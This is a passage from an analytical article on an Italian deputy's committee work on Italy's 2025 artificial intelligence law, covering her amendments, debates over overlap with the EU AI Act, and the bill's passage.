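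Forza Italia could change the calculation more than any amendment. It won about 8% in 2022, so a centre that included it would be roughly twice the size of the Terzo Polo. In July Pastorella called on it to free itself from the Lega, and Gaole raised the possibility of its running alone in 2027. Tajani has given no sign of wanting to. In Libero's *La doppia sfida di Tajani* (2026), published in March, he called the centre right a true political alliance, unlike the left's electoral deals, and said it always moved forward united. By October he was saying that Forza Italia had no need to chase the centre because it already was the centre (Fusani, *Tajani*, 2026). As long as he holds that position, Pastorella's pole has to rely on parties that have each struggled to reach 4% and on any voters it can win from Forza Italia.

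## Committee work and Italy's law on artificial intelligence

A deputy from a small opposition party can rarely pass her own bill, so she has a better chance of changing the law by amending someone else's in committee. Before a bill reaches the floor, one or two of the Chamber's fourteen standing committees hear witnesses, vote on amendments and choose rapporteurs, the deputies who present the bill to the full Chamber. Committees also question ministers and give opinions on the government's draft decrees. Pastorella sits on the IX Committee, which handles transport, post and telecommunications, and therefore much of Italy's digital legislation.

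In spring 2025 the IX Committee and the X Committee (industry, commerce and tourism) jointly examined the government's artificial intelligence bill, C. 2316. The bill dealt with data and servers, subjects Pastorella knew from her work in industry. The debates appear in the Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025), where clerks summarise speeches instead of transcribing them.

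### The government's bill

Meloni's government approved the bill in April 2024, and the Senate passed it on 20 March 2025. Its 28 articles set out general principles, followed by rules for specific fields. Doctors may use AI to support a diagnosis, but they must make the decision themselves, and patients have a right to know that AI is being used. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use it only in a supporting role and must tell their clients. Judges still make every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence. Later articles name two supervisory agencies, allow up to €1 billion of investment in companies working on AI and related technologies, and make it a crime to spread certain harmful content that AI has generated or altered. The government would settle many of the details later by decree.

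By the time the bill reached the Chamber, the EU's AI Act was already in force. It bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Because it is an EU regulation, it applies in Italy without a national law, but each member state had to name the authorities that would enforce it.

Alessio Butti, the undersecretary responsible for digital policy, argued that the bill was consistent with EU law. He told the committees that the government had discussed it with the European Commission and with the European Parliament's rapporteurs on the AI Act, and that its data provisions followed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He said that Italy was the only EU country working on a comprehensive national AI law, and that delay would make its measures obsolete. AgID, the agency for digital public services, and ACN, the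 national cybersecurity agency, were to be the supervisors. Andrea Caroppo of Forza Italia, the IX Committee's rapporteur, said that using existing agencies would avoid creating more authorities and splitting powers among them.

The argument that amendments would delay the bill weakened on 27 May, when the committees learned that the government had tabled one. Both houses must approve the same text, so any change meant another reading in the Senate. Opposition deputies pointed out that accepting a few more amendments would then add little delay. Anna Ascani of the PD complained that for years only one house had really been able to shape a bill, and that the majority was wasting a rare exception. The committees still moved fast, getting through almost everything from article 3 to article 28 in about two and a half hours on 12 June.

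### Pastorella's amendments

Deputies filed 383 amendments, seventeen of them under Pastorella's name. The committees made eight changes to the bill, and she had proposed three of them, alone or alongside others. They rejected ten of her amendments. She withdrew two, one lapsed because a related amendment had passed, and the chair ruled one inadmissible. AssoSoftware (2025), a trade association of software companies, summarised several of the amendments.

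| Amendment | What it would change | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.14 | Rules on minors' consent to the use of their data | Approved after rewording, 17 June |
| 5.13 | Allow strategic data to stay anywhere in the EU, with exceptions | Withdrawn, 12 June |
| 6.5 | Delete the rule that AI for public use must run on servers in Italy | Approved, 12 June |
| 8.10 | Delete ethics committees' approval of data use in health research | Approved, 12 June |
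| 11.9 | Delete the employer's duty to inform workers about AI | Rejected, 12 June |
| 20.2 | Remove AgID from the national AI authorities | Rejected, 12 June |
| 27.1 | Delete the financial neutrality clause | Inadmissible, 20 May |

Of the three that passed, only the one on health research was hers alone. Article 8 declares that public and non-profit researchers serve a significant public interest when they process patients' data to build medical AI, which gives them a legal basis to do so without each patient's consent. The Senate's text also required approval from the relevant ethics committees. The X Committee's rapporteur, Beatriz Colombo of Meloni's party Brothers of Italy, confirmed in the Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025) of 23 June that the Chamber's committees had removed this step. Pastorella did not speak on it. The change makes studies across several hospitals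 easier to start but removes an independent check on the use of medical records. Researchers must still notify the data protection authority, which can block a project.

The servers amendment passed more easily because the PD and the government had tabled identical ones. Under the Senate's text, a ministry could not have used an AI system hosted in Germany or Ireland. The amendment was certain to pass with the government's support, so its adoption is weak evidence of Pastorella's influence.

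She was less successful in trying to change a related rule in article 5, which favours suppliers that keep public bodies' strategic data in Italy. Her proposal would have accepted data centres anywhere in the EU, unless training or running the model involved sensitive data that had not been anonymised, or data critical to national security. Colombo suggested turning it into an order of the day, a non-binding request to the government, and Pastorella withdrew the proposal.

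Francesca Ghirra of the Greens and Left Alliance (AVS), by contrast, proposed that Italy should use AI in full independence from foreign states and private interests, and called for more data centres on Italian soil. However, a data centre's location does not reliably show who controls its data. American companies run data centres in Italy too, and American courts can order them to hand over data they hold abroad. This supports Pastorella's looser rule, although that rule would also have suited the kind of company she used to represent.

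The bill required a parent's consent before a child under fourteen could use AI, and let older children consent for themselves if the information was clear. Forza Italia, the Five Star Movement (M5S), Italia Viva and Pastorella proposed identical amendments. When the rapporteurs offered a version that left out the GDPR, Pastorella asked why, since consent from fourteen was compatible with it. Butti replied that the GDPR applied whether or not the bill named it, but he agreed to postpone the vote. The text that Colombo described to the Chamber did refer to the EU rules, as Pastorella had wanted, though Butti was right that this made little legal difference. M5S had wanted a more substantial change, an age limit of sixteen.

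Pastorella tried to delete the financial neutrality clause in article 27, which forbids new costs to the state budget, so the agencies have to supervise AI with the staff and money they already have. The committee chair ruled her amendment inadmissible because it would have removed this safeguard without funding the costs that might follow. Italy's constitution requires a law that creates new costs to provide the money for them, so the ruling was hard to contest, and the two appeals that deputies lodged that week concerned other amendments. But the chair had also admitted amendments that gave public bodies extra work on the assumption that they could do it with existing resources, and anyone who doubts that assumption has good reason to dislike the clause.

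The committees rejected Pastorella's amendment to article 1, on the law's aims and scope, without debate on 27 May. On 12 June they also rejected her proposal for a new article on general uses of AI in unregulated sectors.

### Did the bill duplicate the AI Act?

Pastorella made her main objection on 28 May, during a debate on an M5S amendment to align the bill's definition of an AI system with the AI Act's. According to the Camera dei deputati's *Commissioni riunite* (2025), she called the bill's timing questionable. The government had meant the bill to anticipate the AI Act, but the Act came into force while parliament was still debating. She argued that the bill now had to fit EU law, and that any departure would add unnecessary and in some cases harmful rules. The committees rejected the amendment.

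She was right about the order of events, but a national law passed in 2025 could still help people prepare, because much of the AI Act had yet to apply. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models were due in August, and most duties for high-risk systems were to come later.

The charge of duplication was already much weaker with regard to definitions. In March, the Senate's rapporteurs had proposed that article 2 refer to the AI Act for any term it did not define, as Il diario del lavoro's *Mercoledì 12 marzo 2025* (2025) shows. In the final law, article 2 also takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act. Article 1, reproduced in the Camera dei deputati's *Allegato A* (2025), requires that the whole law be interpreted and applied in line with the AI Act. These provisions make a contradiction between the two texts less likely, though a company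 still has to read both to know its duties.

The European Commission had raised similar concerns in an opinion on the draft in November 2024. It asked Italy to bring the definitions into line with the AI Act and to avoid obligations that overlapped with it. The Senate's changes met part of that request. Butti was therefore right that the government had discussed the bill with the Commission, but the Commission had found faults in the draft.

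Pastorella's case is stronger on the rules for particular fields. The AI Act varies its duties with the risk, whereas article 13 requires an accountant to tell clients about AI even when the task is trivial. Article 11 requires employers to inform workers about automated systems that make decisions about them or monitor them, but a 2022 decree already required this. The AI Act also requires employers to inform workers about high-risk systems. Deleting the sentence in article 11, as Pastorella proposed, would have removed little legal protection for workers, because the duties in the decree and the AI Act would have remained.

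Other parts of the bill cannot duplicate the AI Act, because they deal with matters the Act leaves to member states. Only Italy can create an offence in its own criminal code or choose which Italian agency supervises the market.

Pastorella also supported additions that are hard to reconcile with her complaint. Later on 28 May she spoke in favour of addressing AI bias, the tendency of some systems to produce results that unfairly disadvantage particular groups. Enrico Cappelletti of M5S wanted to define the term in article 2. Butti objected that the AI Act contained no such definition and that scientists had found a single definition practically impossible.

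Pastorella answered that the AI Act still addresses the problem, since it lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to prevent or reduce discriminatory results. For example, a provider needs to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether recruitment software treats ethnic groups differently. She said the government could deal with bias elsewhere in the bill if it did not want a definition. But if the AI Act already covers bias, an Italian clause on it could be one of the unnecessary layers she had just criticised.

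The tension is sharper on copyright. On 12 June Pastorella backed identical amendments from her Azione colleague Fabrizio Benzoni and the PD's Vinicio Peluffo. According to the PD's Andrea Casu, the amendments would have required developers to obtain consent before training AI on protected works, and would have required public registers of all the works used. Pastorella argued that EU law already dealt with the subject and so gave Italy a legal basis to act. She said that taking inspiration from someone's work was legitimate but must not become plagiarism.

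EU copyright law generally lets developers copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not objected. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to provide a summary of their training material, not a full register. The amendments would therefore have gone well beyond EU rules. There is a reasonable case for going further, since few authors know how to object or can tell when a company has used their work. But developers would have faced stricter rules in Italy than in France or Germany, the kind of divergence Pastorella had warned against. The committees rejected both amendments.

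### What the other opposition parties wanted

Other deputies shared Pastorella's complaint about duplication. Ghirra called the bill redundant, and Antonino Iaria of M5S said that repeating EU rules added nothing for citizens or businesses. But their parties mostly wanted to add protections or money, while several of Pastorella's amendments would have removed requirements.

The PD's main concern was supervision. Ascani argued that AgID and ACN were open to government influence, and that the government might itself use high-risk AI, so the supervisor should be independent of it. The PD proposed a new authority for AI and neurotechnologies. Salvatore Deidda, the IX Committee's chair and a member of Brothers of Italy, replied that even authorities called independent often consist of people with clear political backgrounds. Butti added that no EU country had created an independent authority specifically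 for this purpose. Spain had a dedicated AI agency, but it was attached to a ministry. The AI Act lets each state choose its authority but requires that authority to act independently and impartially, so the government's freedom to choose only partly answered Ascani's objection.

Emma Pavanelli of M5S called the €300 million in funding completely inadequate and said that Italy risked falling behind and losing more of its skilled people. Caroppo answered that the sum was substantial given that Italy's whole AI market was worth €1.2 billion in 2024. Market size is an odd way to judge the funding, because a government that thinks the market is too small has a reason to spend more. The PD asked for much larger sums, including a fund of €400 million a year for what it called "natural intelligence".

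The differences were widest on work. M5S wanted to void employers' decisions that relied on an automated system if the employer had not informed the worker, and to ban automated dismissals. AVS proposed letting workers stop the use of a system if they believed its data harmed their image or productivity. The PD wanted unions and employers' associations to sit on a new body monitoring AI at work. The committees rejected all these proposals.

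None of Pastorella's committee speeches dealt with the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI. Iaria came closest when he defended an amendment to ban AI that would let war machines train themselves. He compared such machines to the Terminator and asked for a degree of human control over their training and use. The committees rejected that amendment too.

### The vote and the law in practice

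Benzoni spoke for Azione when the full Chamber opened its debate on 23 June. He did so again before the final vote on 25 June, according to the list of speakers in that day's *Resoconto stenografico* (Camera dei deputati, 2025). The Chamber passed the bill by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. The Partito Democratico said in *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) that it had voted against the bill because of its lack of resources, protection for workers and security for sensitive data.

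The bill then returned to the Senate, which gave it final approval on 17 September (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025). It became Law 132 of 23 September 2025 and took effect on 10 October.

Much of the law depends on later decrees. In July 2026 the IX Committee held a hearing on a draft that would set the powers of the national authorities and regulate the use of AI in training and education. Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, was one of the witnesses. In *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421* (2026), she criticised the two-authority arrangement as cumbersome and noted that neither authority was autonomous from the government. Pastorella's rejected amendment on AgID might have simplified the arrangement, but it would not have made ACN more independent.
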